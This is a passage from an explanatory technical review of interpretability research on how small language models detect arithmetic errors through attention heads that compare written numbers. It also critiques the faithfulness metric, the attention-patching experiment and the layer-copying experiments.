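A ranking of edges is not yet a circuit, because it does not say where to stop. For that, Bertolazzi and colleagues used faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers on its own:

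$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{C_n^{\text{invalid}} - C_n^{\text{valid}}}{M_n^{\text{invalid}} - M_n^{\text{valid}}} \times 100\%$$

$C_n$ and $M_n$ are the logits of the circuit and the full model on pair $n$. If the full model's logit difference is 3 and the circuit's is 2.4, faithfulness is 80%. A positive value means the circuit and the full model give the higher logit to the same word, and a value above 100% means the circuit does so by a larger margin.

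A circuit cannot run alone, since the rest of the network has to output something. One standard solution is to run the model on one prompt and overwrite every edge outside the circuit with its value from the paired prompt. Information about the error can then reach the verdict only through the circuit's edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes this method and several alternatives. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the software library that Miller and colleagues released for such tests.

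For each template and error type, the search went as follows:

1. Compute the scores of all edges at all token positions, using 5,000 pairs.
2. Take the 100 edges with the highest scores as the first candidate circuit.
3. Measure its faithfulness on the remaining 1,000 pairs.
4. If the result lies between 99% and 101%, stop. Otherwise add the next 20 edges in the ranking and go back to step 3.

The narrow target makes the result look more exact than it is. Faithfulness here is an average of ratios, and pairs on which the full model is nearly undecided can dominate it. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two pairs are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratios are 75% and 200%. Their average is 137.5%, although the circuit's total of 4 is only 89% of the model's total of 4.5. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the GPT-2 circuit that works out which of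 two people receives an object, where averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages. The original study had scored that circuit at 87%, but the median rose well above 100% when Miller and colleagues overwrote edges instead of whole components. The circuit also matched the model on average but missed by a wide margin on many individual prompts. A faithfulness of 100% for the error-detection circuits therefore means that they account for the average strength of the verdict under one testing method, but not necessarily that they match the model closely on each prompt.

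### How large the circuits are

The search always produced a circuit of a few hundred edges. The table gives the average size across the eight templates, with the smallest and largest in brackets.

| Model | Edges in the model, per token position | Circuit for errors in the result | Circuit for errors in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84,715 | 346 (142–721) | 130 (101–208) |
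| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 84,715 | 263 (102–340) | 152 (100–323) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 389,971 | 250 (180–443) | 310 (200–561) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 1,592,881 | 574 (285–886) | 532 (422–683) |

Bertolazzi and colleagues report that the circuits contain less than 0.1% of all edges. The largest Qwen circuit has 721 edges, about 0.01% of the total over an 80-token prompt. Dividing 721 by 84,715 gives 0.85% instead, because 84,715 is the total for one token position, while the circuit extends over all of them.

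The number of edges varies much more between models than the size of the circuits. Phi-3-Mini has almost 19 times as many edges as the Qwen models, because it has more heads and therefore many more possible connections between them. Its circuits for errors in the result are only about twice as large on average.

These circuits are probably not the smallest possible. The search could not return a circuit with fewer than 100 edges, and several of the circuits in the Qwen models had 100 or slightly more.

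### One circuit for all eight templates

A circuit found on one template may include edges that respond to its particular wording. To remove them, the researchers compared the eight circuits for each error type. The same element sits at a different position in each template, so they first gave corresponding positions a common label, such as "equals sign", "second digit of the result" or "second digit of the final answer". They then calculated in what share of the eight circuits $C_1, \dots, C_8$ each edge $e$ appears:

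$$f(e) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}[e \in C_i]$$

The soft intersection circuit contains every edge with $f(e)$ of at least some threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 1/8$ it is the union of the eight circuits, and with $\tau = 8/8$ it contains only the edges that all eight share. The researchers tried every threshold and chose the one that best balanced faithfulness against size.

For errors in the final answer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the strictest threshold was sufficient. Only 53 edges appear in all eight circuits, and these reach almost 100% faithfulness on average across the templates. This confirms that the search on single templates, with its minimum of 100 edges, kept more than necessary. Errors in the result required a looser threshold of 5/8, which leaves 245 edges. In the other three models, the thresholds lie between 6/8 and 8/8.

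A small set of edges works for all eight templates, which is good evidence that the circuit does not depend on the exact phrasing. It is weaker evidence about checking in general, because every template consists of an equation followed by a sentence that repeats its result.

### Where the edges are

In all four models and for both error types, most of the edges lie in the middle layers at the position of the final answer (the "13" or "16" in the sentence about Jane's apples). A smaller group lies in the higher layers at the last token of the prompt, and these edges mostly connect MLPs to the final output. Phi-3-Mini has more edges in this second group than the other models, including some from attention heads.

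Part of this pattern follows from the method. The two prompts in a pair differ in a single token, the number (or digit) that is wrong in one of them. All activations before that token are identical in the two runs, so their difference is zero and every edge there scores zero. The method therefore cannot assign importance to edges at the operands or at the equals sign, where models that store 13 as one token have already computed the sum. The absence of these positions from the circuits does not show that the verdict does not depend on the operands.

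When the error is in the final answer, this restriction excludes every position before the answer, which leaves few positions for the edges. The restriction may also help explain why these circuits are smaller in the Qwen models, although it applies to Llama-3.2-3B too, where the circuits are larger on average.

Errors in the result are more informative. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the two runs differ from the "6" of 16 onwards. Most of the high-scoring edges are at the final answer, several words later, although a model that compared the written result with its own sum could detect the error at the "6". The sum is the same at both positions, but by the final answer the text contains a second number, and the attention heads there compare it with the first.

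### Do both types of error use the same circuit?

If the models detect both types of error by comparing the same two numbers, the two circuits should share most of their edges. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this with the intersection over minimum, the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit:

$$\text{IoM} = \frac{|C_{\text{result}} \cap C_{\text{answer}}|}{\min\left(|C_{\text{result}}|,\ |C_{\text{answer}}|\right)}$$

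A value of 1 means the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The researchers also ran the shared edges as a separate circuit and measured its faithfulness on each type of error.

| Model | Shared edges | Edges in either circuit | IoM | Faithfulness of shared edges, error in the result | Faithfulness of shared edges, error in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49 | 249 | 0.92 | 78.6% | 82.6% |
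| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 66 | 0.91 | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 141 | 0.75 | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 235 | 340 | 0.91 | 73.0% | 72.0% |

This much overlap cannot be a coincidence, because each circuit contains only a tiny fraction of a model's millions of edges. But both circuits have to produce the word "invalid", so they would probably share the late MLPs at the last token even if the models detected the two errors in different ways.

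The measure also tends to give higher scores when the circuits differ in size. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for errors in the final answer has 53 edges, and 49 of them also belong to the circuit for errors in the result. That second circuit has 245 edges, so the shared edges make up only a fifth of it. They still recover 78.6% of the logit difference on errors in the result, so the other 196 add comparatively little. This recovery is the best support for the researchers' view that a single circuit handles both types of error.

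A few edges can matter a great deal, though. The 53 edges in the circuit for errors in the final answer have a faithfulness of almost 100%, while the 49 shared ones have 82.6% on the same errors, so leaving out four edges loses about a sixth of the logit difference. The loss is larger in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, despite a high overlap. Its smaller circuit has about 22 edges, judging by the reported overlap, and 20 of them are shared. Those 20 recover less than half of the logit difference on either type of error, which Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute to their small number. The union of the two circuits has 66 edges and recovers about 99%. The shared edges therefore explain only part of how this model detects these errors, which it does almost perfectly.

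## Attention heads that compare written numbers instead of checking the sum

Most edges in the error-detection circuits are at the final answer, the first point at which both written numbers have appeared. Bertolazzi and colleagues found several attention heads there, which they call consistency heads, whose attention depends on whether the two numbers match. These heads can detect the mismatch in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", but there is no mismatch to detect when the same wrong number appears in both places.

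### How a head compares two digits

An attention head can compare two tokens without doing any arithmetic, because it gets its attention scores by comparing vectors. It computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position and a key vector $k_j$ for each position up to and including that one. The attention score is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

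where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. If the query and the key both encode the digit at their position, the dot product is largest where the digits are the same.

Suppose the "6" of "Jane has 16 apples" is the sixtieth token of a prompt, and the exponent is 0 everywhere except at the last digit of the equation's result. If that digit is also a 6, the exponent there might be 5, and the head gives it $e^5/(e^5 + 59)$, or 72% of its attention. If the digit is a 3, the exponent might be 1, and the share falls to 4%. Neither share depends on the values of the operands, 5 and 8.

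The paper's main example is head 2 of layer 12 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B (numbered from 0), which belongs to the circuit for errors in the result. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged its attention scores over 5,000 prompts of each of four types. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so there are two scores: how strongly the first digit of the final answer attends to the first digit of the result, and how strongly the second digit attends to the second. The table lists these scores with the correct verdict and the verdict of a model that only compares the two written numbers.

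| Prompt | Attention between first digits | Attention between second digits | Correct verdict | Verdict from comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the result: 5 + 8 = 16, Jane has 13 apples | high | low | invalid | invalid |
| Error in the final answer: 5 + 8 = 13, Jane has 16 apples | high | low | invalid | invalid |
| No error: 5 + 8 = 13, Jane has 13 apples | high | high | valid | valid |
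| Consistent error: 5 + 8 = 16, Jane has 16 apples | high | high | invalid | valid |

The attention between the first digits is always high because both are always "1". The attention between the second digits is high whether the solution is correct or contains a consistent error.

This pattern could come from a head that compares numbers or from one that looks for an earlier copy of any token. Each prompt also repeats the name "Jane" and the word "apples". If the head links those repeats too, it matches repeated tokens in general, including numbers. That would not weaken the explanation of the verdicts, but it would make the name "consistency head" too specific.

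The scores are also averages, so a high score between matching digits could come from a head that responds equally to all ten digits or from one that responds strongly to some and weakly to others. Separate scores for each digit would distinguish the two.

### Heads that respond to mismatches

Some heads show the opposite pattern, with high attention between the two numbers when they differ. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these (in)consistency heads. A dot product can produce this pattern too, since a head might attend to the equation's result by default and attend elsewhere when the result's digit matches the current one. A model with both kinds of head has one signal that grows when the numbers agree and another that grows when they disagree.

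The researchers found such heads in all four models.

| Model | Layers | Heads in the model | Consistency heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 336 | layer 12: heads 0, 2, 10; layer 13: heads 0, 1, 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 336 | layer 13: heads 0, 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 672 | layer 4: head 14; layer 5: head 3; layer 7: head 11; layer 8: head 1; layer 10: heads 5, 18 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 32 | 1,024 | layer 10: heads 1, 5, 14; layer 14: head 19; layer 16: head 18 |

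The paper sometimes uses "consistency heads" for both kinds and does not separate them in its list. It gives no numerical threshold for what counts as a consistency head, so the number identified in each model depends partly on the researchers' judgement of the attention patterns.

Of the 19 heads, 18 are in the first half of their model's layers, and the other is in the layer just after the midpoint. In Llama-3.2-3B they start as early as layer 4, possibly because of how the model splits numbers into tokens. Llama stores 16 as one token, so a head can compare two whole numbers at once, using information available from the first layer. Qwen stores each digit as a separate token, so a head has to match the second digit of one number with the second digit of the other, rather than with another digit in the prompt, and this may take a few more layers to prepare. The four models differ in too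 many other ways for a comparison between them to test this explanation.

The two heads in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B have the same layer and head numbers as two of the six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Head numbers are arbitrary, so those of two models trained separately from scratch would match only by chance. The match therefore suggests that both models got these heads from the same earlier model and that the additional training in mathematics left them in place.

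### How the models judge consistent errors

If the models rely on these heads, they should do well on single errors and badly on consistent ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of prompts for each of the eight templates. One prompt in each pair had a consistent error and the other had none. The scores are again the share of pairs with both verdicts right, and the first two columns repeat the scores for single errors.

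| Model | Error in the result | Error in the final answer | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% ± 6.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% ± 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% ± 9.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% ± 18.4 |
| Comparison alone | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Three of the models score below the 25% that coin flips would achieve. This does not mean that they have some knowledge of the sum and use it the wrong way round. Suppose a model outputs "invalid" with probability $p$ for either prompt, regardless of whether the sum is right. It gets a pair correct when it outputs "invalid" for the first prompt and "valid" for the second, which has probability

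$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The score is highest at $p = 0.5$, which is a coin flip. At $p = 0.035$ it is 3.4%, which matches the result for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. That model therefore behaves as if it accepted about 96 or 97% of solutions with matching numbers, whether or not the sum is right. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding $p$ is about 0.14.

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B gets 99% of the single-error pairs right, so it must accept at least 99% of the error-free solutions in them. If it accepts error-free solutions in the new pairs at the same rate, rejecting them accounts for at most one percentage point of its 96.6% failure rate on those pairs. It must therefore accept more than 95% of the consistent errors. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-3B gives at least 75%.

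The math model comes closest to only comparing the written numbers, as it has the best scores on single errors and the worst on consistent ones. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but less training in mathematics, is much worse at single errors and somewhat better at consistent ones. Judging by these two models, mathematical training can make the comparison more reliable without teaching the model to check the sum.

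Phi-3-Mini is different because its score of 41% is above the maximum that a model could reach without any information about whether the sum is right, so at least some of this information must affect its verdicts. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found signs of the correct sum in its middle layers, earlier than in most of the other models. Phi-3-Mini's score varies a lot between templates, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so the wording seems to influence whether the model uses what it has computed.

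These results support the idea that the models compare written numbers, but they do not show which components do it. Any part of the network that compared the two numbers would produce the same scores. Linking the behaviour to the consistency heads requires intervening on those heads.

### Patching the heads' attention

The intervention makes the heads attend as if Jane's two numbers were different. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the heads' attention scores and not their outputs, so it differs from the activation patching of a whole head:

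1. Run the model on a prompt with an error in the result only, "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and save the attention matrix of each consistency head.
2. Multiply these matrices by a scaling factor $\alpha$, which is 3.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, 3.3 for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and 3.4 for Phi-3-Mini.
3. Run the model on the consistent error, "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", but use the scaled matrices in place of the heads' own.
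4. Record the verdict.

In symbols, for each head $h$:

$$A^h(\text{consistent error}) \leftarrow \alpha \cdot A^h(\text{error in the result})$$

Over 1,000 pairs, patching the consistency heads substantially raised accuracy on consistent errors in all four models. The researchers patched only six of 336 heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and two of 336 in its math version. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen heads. They conclude from the comparison that a few consistency heads can effectively control the models' error detection.

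The experiment tests what causes the model's verdict. The higher accuracy does not mean that the patched models are better at checking sums, because the experimenter knew that the solution was wrong and chose to take the attention scores from a prompt in which the numbers disagree. No step of the procedure compares 16 with 13. If the explanation is right, applying the same patch to Jane's correct solution should make the model reject it.

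Llama-3.1-8B sometimes makes mistakes even when its only task is to compare two written numbers, 9.11 and 9.8. According to NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a group led by Gustavo Sandoval completely repaired this error by intervening on eight heads in layer 10, which improved accuracy by 60%. This agrees with the finding that a few heads in the first half of a model can change the result of its comparison of two written numbers. The group also reports that even-numbered heads specialise in numerical comparison while odd-numbered heads have other functions. This division needs more explanation, since nothing in the transformer architecture gives even-numbered heads a special role.

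### The effect of the scaling factor

Multiplying the attention scores by $\alpha$ makes the patching result hard to interpret. When $\alpha$ is 3.1, the scores at one position sum to 3.1 instead of 1, and a score of 0.6 becomes 1.86, which no head can produce on its own. The paper describes $\alpha$ as controlling the influence of the patched activation. Its value differs slightly between models, which suggests that the researchers adjusted it for each one, but the paper does not explain how.

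To see what the scaling adds, take a head in the first layer that the experimenter patches, so that the vectors $x_j$ it reads are unchanged. Let $A$ be its normal attention on the consistent error and $A'$ its attention on the single error. The patch changes what the head writes at position $i$ by

$$\Delta h_i = \underbrace{W_O \sum_j \left(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\right) W_V\, x_j}_{\text{different attention}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\alpha - 1)\, W_O \sum_j A'_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j}_{\text{larger output}}$$

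The first term is the effect of attending as if the numbers were different, which the experiment is meant to test. The second term comes from the scaling alone. With $\alpha = 3.1$, it is 2.1 times the head's entire output under the new attention scores, including anything the head copies from positions unrelated to the two numbers.

If the two prompts differ only in the final answer, they are identical up to its last digit. $A'$ equals $A$ at every earlier token, so the first term is zero and an unscaled patch would change nothing there. As the formula is written, the scaled patch roughly triples the head's output at all of these tokens, including the instruction and the operands, so later layers receive distorted input from the start of the prompt.

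The scaling does not simply exaggerate the mismatch, even at the digit that matters. For example, a consistency head might give 60% of its attention to the matching digit and 40% to an unrelated token in the consistent error, but 10% to the result's digit and 90% to the unrelated token in the single error.

| | Attention to the result's digit | Attention to the unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent error, no patch | 0.60 | 0.40 |
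| Patch without scaling | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Patch with $\alpha = 3.1$ | 0.31 | 2.79 |

In this example, the scaled patch reduces attention to the result's digit less than the unscaled patch does. Attention to the unrelated token changes most, rising to about seven times its original value. Scaling does strengthen the relevant signal for an inconsistency head, because its attention between the two numbers is high for the single error. The list of patched heads does not show how many are of each kind.

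The simplest additional test would be to set $\alpha$ to 1. If accuracy still rose, the scaling would not matter much. A second test would keep the factor of 3.1 but take the attention scores from an error-free prompt, where the numbers match. The verdict should stay "valid". If it changed to "invalid", the larger output would be responsible, not the mismatch.

### The choice of control heads

Patching random heads is meant to test whether just any large disturbance would turn "valid" into "invalid". The control heads should therefore match the consistency heads as closely as possible in everything except their response to matching numbers, but the two groups are at different depths in the model.

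| Model | Layers of the consistency heads | Layers of the control heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13 | 1, 4, 9, 10, 11, 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 13, 13 | 4, 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 10 | 1, 4, 9, 10, 11, 27 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 10, 10, 10, 14, 16 | 0, 3, 8, 20, 23 |

Llama-3.2-3B is the only model in which a control head shares a layer with a consistency head. Three of the models have a control head in layer 27, their last layer. A head in the last layer can affect the verdict only through what it writes at the last token, because no later layer can carry what it writes at the final answer to the end of the prompt. The math model has only two control heads, and one of them is in the last layer.

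A closer control would patch other heads from the same layers. Layers 12 and 13 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B have 24 heads in total, and 18 of them are not on the list. Patching several random sets of six from these 18 would show how often a disturbance of this size at this depth changes the verdict. The published control uses one set per model, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between sets.

The patch probably also changes the attention of the random heads less than that of the heads in the error-detection circuit. Most heads are unlikely to respond to whether Jane's two numbers match, so their attention will be almost the same in both prompts, and the patch will mostly just scale their output. That makes the random heads a reasonable check on scaling in general, but tripling the output of a head in the error-detection circuit may affect the verdict much more than tripling the output of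 a head that has little influence on it.

### What the heads contribute in normal runs

The patching copies attention scores only from the single error into the consistent error, so it tests whether the heads' attention is sufficient to produce "invalid", but not whether it is necessary. Testing necessity would require the opposite patch, from the consistent error into the single error. If other heads make the same comparison, the model would still answer "invalid" after that patch.

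Accuracy can also mislead as a measure because it records only which of the two words has the higher logit. A patch that moves the logit difference from −0.1 to +0.1 counts as much as one that moves it from −3 to +3, although the first barely changes the probabilities. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through its training and scored patches both by the model's top answer and by its whole output distribution. The two measures agreed on most components, but some attention heads, which the study calls ghost heads, looked important by the top answer and had almost no effect on the distribution. Reporting the change in the logit difference would show whether any of the consistency heads are ghost heads.

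The attention patterns also don't show what information the heads write. When the "6" of "Jane has 16 apples" attends to the "6" of "5 + 8 = 16", the head might write a general signal that the numbers match, which later layers turn into "valid". Or it might only copy the digit from the equation, and an MLP would then have to compare the two digits.

An edge leaving a head in these circuits shows which component reads the head's output, but not how the output affects that component. An experimenter could find out by patching the head's output at the final answer and tracking the effect on the MLPs that read it. A narrower test would change only the attention score between the last digits of the two numbers, keeping it within its natural range and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

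## Why the computed sum arrives too late for the check

The consistency heads compare two numbers that are both in the text. If one were instead the 13 that the model computes, the comparison would check the arithmetic. All four models do compute the sum, since they complete the equations in their prompts correctly every time. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, the sum arrives too late for the check because the models evaluate a solution in their middle layers and finish computing the sum only in higher ones.

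### Where the sum takes shape

To find the components that compute the sum, the researchers repeated their circuit search with a different pair of prompts. They cut Jane's solution off after "5 + 8 =" and paired it with a copy that has other numbers, such as "3 + 9 =". Neither prompt contains an error, and the model should continue with 13 in one case and 12 in the other. (For the Qwen models, the prompts presumably have to continue up to the "1", because both results begin with that digit and the correct next tokens would otherwise be the same.)

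The resulting circuits are small, averaging about 180 edges in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and between 105 and 155 in the other three models. Each model's final circuit contains only the edges shared by all eight templates, and most of these edges are in higher layers. The search keeps only the edges with the largest effects, so it can miss a step that the model spreads over many edges with small effects. Bringing the operands together may be such a step, since other studies place it in the middle layers. The circuits are therefore better evidence of where the result forms than of where the computation begins.

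Linear probes read the correct sum almost perfectly from the upper layers of all four models, which is consistent with the circuits. A probe that always outputs 10 would be right about 20% of the time if all pairs of digits are equally common, because nine of the 45 possible pairs add up to 10. The researchers trained each probe for only one pass through its data, and longer training might have revealed the sum a few layers earlier.

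The sum probably forms gradually. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the value a probe reads gets closer to the true answer from layer to layer. A middle layer might therefore hold a rough value, such as "around 13", which would be enough to reject "5 + 8 = 19" but not "5 + 8 = 14". If the models use such an estimate, they should detect large consistent errors more often than small ones. This would be easy to test with the existing prompts.

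### What a middle layer can read

A consistency head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B reads vectors that contain only the tokens' embeddings and the outputs of layers 0 to 11. Each of those layers also receives only the embeddings and the outputs of the layers before it, so their outputs cannot contain results from later layers. If the sum forms in layer 22, only layers 23 to 27 can use it.

The restriction also applies at later positions, so repeating the problem in the prompt would not help. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) calls such information "depth-frozen" because it remains available for the rest of the text, but only to higher layers. The restriction makes training efficient because a model can process all positions in parallel if no layer has to wait for a higher layer at an earlier position.

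A model can get around the restriction by writing the sum out. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that a written token can carry only a little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. That is enough for Jane's problem, since the nine possible sums need just over 3 bits. But Bertolazzi and colleagues take the verdict from the first word after the prompt, so the model cannot write the sum first.

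### Why a late check is still possible

The restriction does not make a real check impossible. A 28-layer model with the sum in layer 22 could, in principle, check Jane's solution like this:

1. In layer 23, a head at the "6" of "5 + 8 = 16" reads the position just before it, the "1", where the model has already predicted a 3.
2. The MLP in layer 23 compares the 3 with the 6.
3. In layer 24, a head at the last token of the prompt fetches the outcome.
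4. The MLPs in layers 24 to 27 turn the outcome into "invalid".

The late layers seem to hold information that a check could use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes that predict whether a model's own answer is wrong perform near chance in early layers and much better in late ones. So the order of the layers explains the failure only because the models have learned to compare numbers in the middle layers. Training could have produced a comparison in later layers, but perhaps it did not because comparing the written numbers gives the right verdict on most texts.

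The error-detection circuits cannot rule out a late comparison. Edges at positions before the error always score zero, including those that carry the computed sum away from the "1" of the result. A late comparison would therefore appear in the circuits only through the MLPs that act on its outcome, and the circuits do contain late MLPs at the last token. The better evidence against an effective late check is that the models accept most consistent errors.

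### Does an earlier sum help?

If timing is the problem, a model that computes the sum earlier should be better at detecting consistent errors. Comparing the four models gives a rough test of this.

| Model | Layers of the consistency heads | Sum readable in middle layers? | Pairs with a consistent error judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 10–16 | yes, to some extent | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 12–13 | no | 12.4% |
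| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–10 | no | 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 13 | unclear | 3.4% |

Phi-3-Mini fits the explanation well, but Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B may not. Bertolazzi and colleagues say in one place that only Phi-3-Mini has significant probe accuracy in the middle layers, but in a figure caption they also report moderate accuracy there for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. If the caption is right, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B encodes the sum earlier than two models that do better on consistent errors, even though it has the worst score on them.

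A probe could also reach moderate accuracy before the model has added anything. Suppose the vector contains the sizes of both operands, each along its own direction. A linear probe can add these into a value $z$ and give every candidate sum $s$ the score

$$sz - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s - z)^2$$

which is highest when $s = z$. For 5 and 8, the candidate 13 scores 84.5, while 12 and 14 each score 84. The right answer wins, but by so little that slight noise would often make the probe miss by one. This is an inference about the method, not something the researchers tested. It would explain how the math model could have moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers without having a sum to use.

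The same doubt applies to Phi-3-Mini, although its 41% shows that some information about the sum reaches the verdict. That information may come from the middle layers, or the late attention heads in the model's error-detection circuits may perform part of a late check. Disabling those heads and measuring whether the 41% drops would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Copying the sum to an early layer

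Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the timing explanation more directly by giving an early layer the sum. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the procedure for Jane's consistent error was:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream in layer 22 at the first digit of the result, the "1" of "5 + 8 = 16".
2. Run it again and add this vector to the residual stream in layer 1 at the second digit, the "6".
3. Let the rest of the model continue from there and record the verdict.

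In symbols:

$$x^{(1)}_{\text{second}} \leftarrow x^{(1)}_{\text{second}} + x^{(22)}_{\text{first}}$$

At the "1", the model is predicting the next digit and has no access to the wrong digit, 6, that follows. The saved vector therefore contains the model's own prediction, 3. Adding this vector in layer 1 makes the prediction available well before the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13.

Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, from 12.4% to roughly 93%. Accuracy on errors in the result alone did not fall markedly. The researchers conclude that the added vector complements the information already at that position instead of overwriting it. They used one pair of layers for each model:

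| Model | Copied from layer | Added in layer | First consistency head in layer | Gain on consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 22 | 1 | 12 | about 81 points |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 22 | 1 | 13 | significant |
| Phi-3-Mini | 24 | 1 | 10 | significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 2 | 4 | more modest |

Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute Llama's smaller gain to the simplicity of their method, but there are more specific possible explanations. Llama stores 16 as a single token, so the positions that work for Qwen have no exact counterpart in Llama. Layer 16 may also be slightly too early, since Naganna and colleagues could reliably read results from this model only at layer 18 and later. And Llama's first consistency head comes two layers after the addition, which leaves few layers to process the new information.

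The paper's description leaves unclear whether the researchers added the vector in both runs of each pair or only in the run with the error, and how much the experiment shows depends on this. If they added it in both, a disturbance that just made the model output "invalid" would score zero, so the gain is strong evidence that the vector's content matters. If they changed only the run with the error, as they did when they patched the consistency heads, any vector that pushed the model towards "invalid" would have raised the score without harming accuracy on single errors.

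### The added vector as a source of mismatch

Even if both runs received the vector, the model may not be checking the sum in the way the experiment suggests. Every sum and every wrong number in these prompts begins with 1, so the vector at the first digit only has to predict the correct second digit. Adding it at the second digit puts a 3 next to the written 6. One inference from this design is that the vector may simply create a mismatch that the existing comparison heads can detect.

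| Prompt | Digit in the equation | Digit added by the vector | Digit in the final answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 3 | 3 | 3 | valid |
| Error in the result | 6 | 3 | 3 | invalid |
| Consistent error | 6 | 3 | 6 | invalid |

A model that outputs "valid" only when all three digits agree gets every row right. It still relies on comparing digits, but the experimenter has now included the correct digit in the comparison.

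The reported results suggest that the vector does not completely replace the written 6. If it did, an error in the result would look like a match between 3 and 3, and accuracy on such errors would collapse, unless the vector also tends to produce "invalid" in general. But the vector seems to do more than create an ordinary mismatch. In the earlier test, Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged only about 60% of pairs with a single error, compared with roughly 93% of consistent errors after the vector was added. The vector's size may explain this. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector from layer 22 is probably much larger than the vectors normally found at layer 1.

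This explanation is compatible with the claim about timing, because under both, the middle layers can produce the right verdict once they have the right digit, which they normally lack. But the experimenter not only moved the digit to an earlier layer but also placed it at the position that the comparison heads attend to. A model that had the sum earlier would still need to learn to move it there on its own.

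Several additional experiments would help:

- Adding the vector at higher and higher layers would show whether the gain disappears just above the consistency heads, as the timing explanation predicts.
- Disabling those heads during the intervention would show whether the gain depends on them.
- Adding an ordinary embedding of the digit 3 would show whether the vector from layer 22 contributes anything beyond the digit.

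Results with the wrong first digit would be a harder test. In "17 + 8 = 35", the model has already read a wrong digit at the "3", so the vector there may no longer contain a usable prediction of 25. The experimenter would have to copy the vector from the equals sign instead, before the model has read any of the wrong result.

### A similar delay in factual recall

Researchers had already found a similar problem in questions that require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) built 82,020 such questions and studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They looked especially at cases where a model knew both facts separately but failed the combined question.

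To find where John Lennon appears in the network, they copied vectors into a second prompt that makes the model describe the entity each vector encodes. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, Lennon first appeared at the word "Imagine" in layer 9, on average. When the model answered correctly, Yoko Ono first appeared at the end of the question around layer 16. In four of the six models, the intermediate person appeared later on average when the model got the question wrong, although the difference was sometimes tiny.

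Biran and colleagues suggest that these models run out of suitable layers. The early layers contain many facts, but the model can look up Lennon's spouse only after identifying Lennon, and by then it may have reached layers that do not contain this fact. To test this, they introduced back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

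That range is a best case because a question counts as fixed if any pair of a later and an earlier layer works, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. A comparison with equally many arbitrary patches would show how many of these successes are due to chance. The researchers also report that back-patching keeps 100% of the originally correct answers, but this means little under the same rule, since one harmless patch per question is enough. They do not consider back-patching a practical way to answer questions, because it offers no way to choose the layers in advance.

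The intervention on Jane's apples has the same basic idea but differs in several respects:

| | Back-patching | Copying the sum |
|---|---|---|
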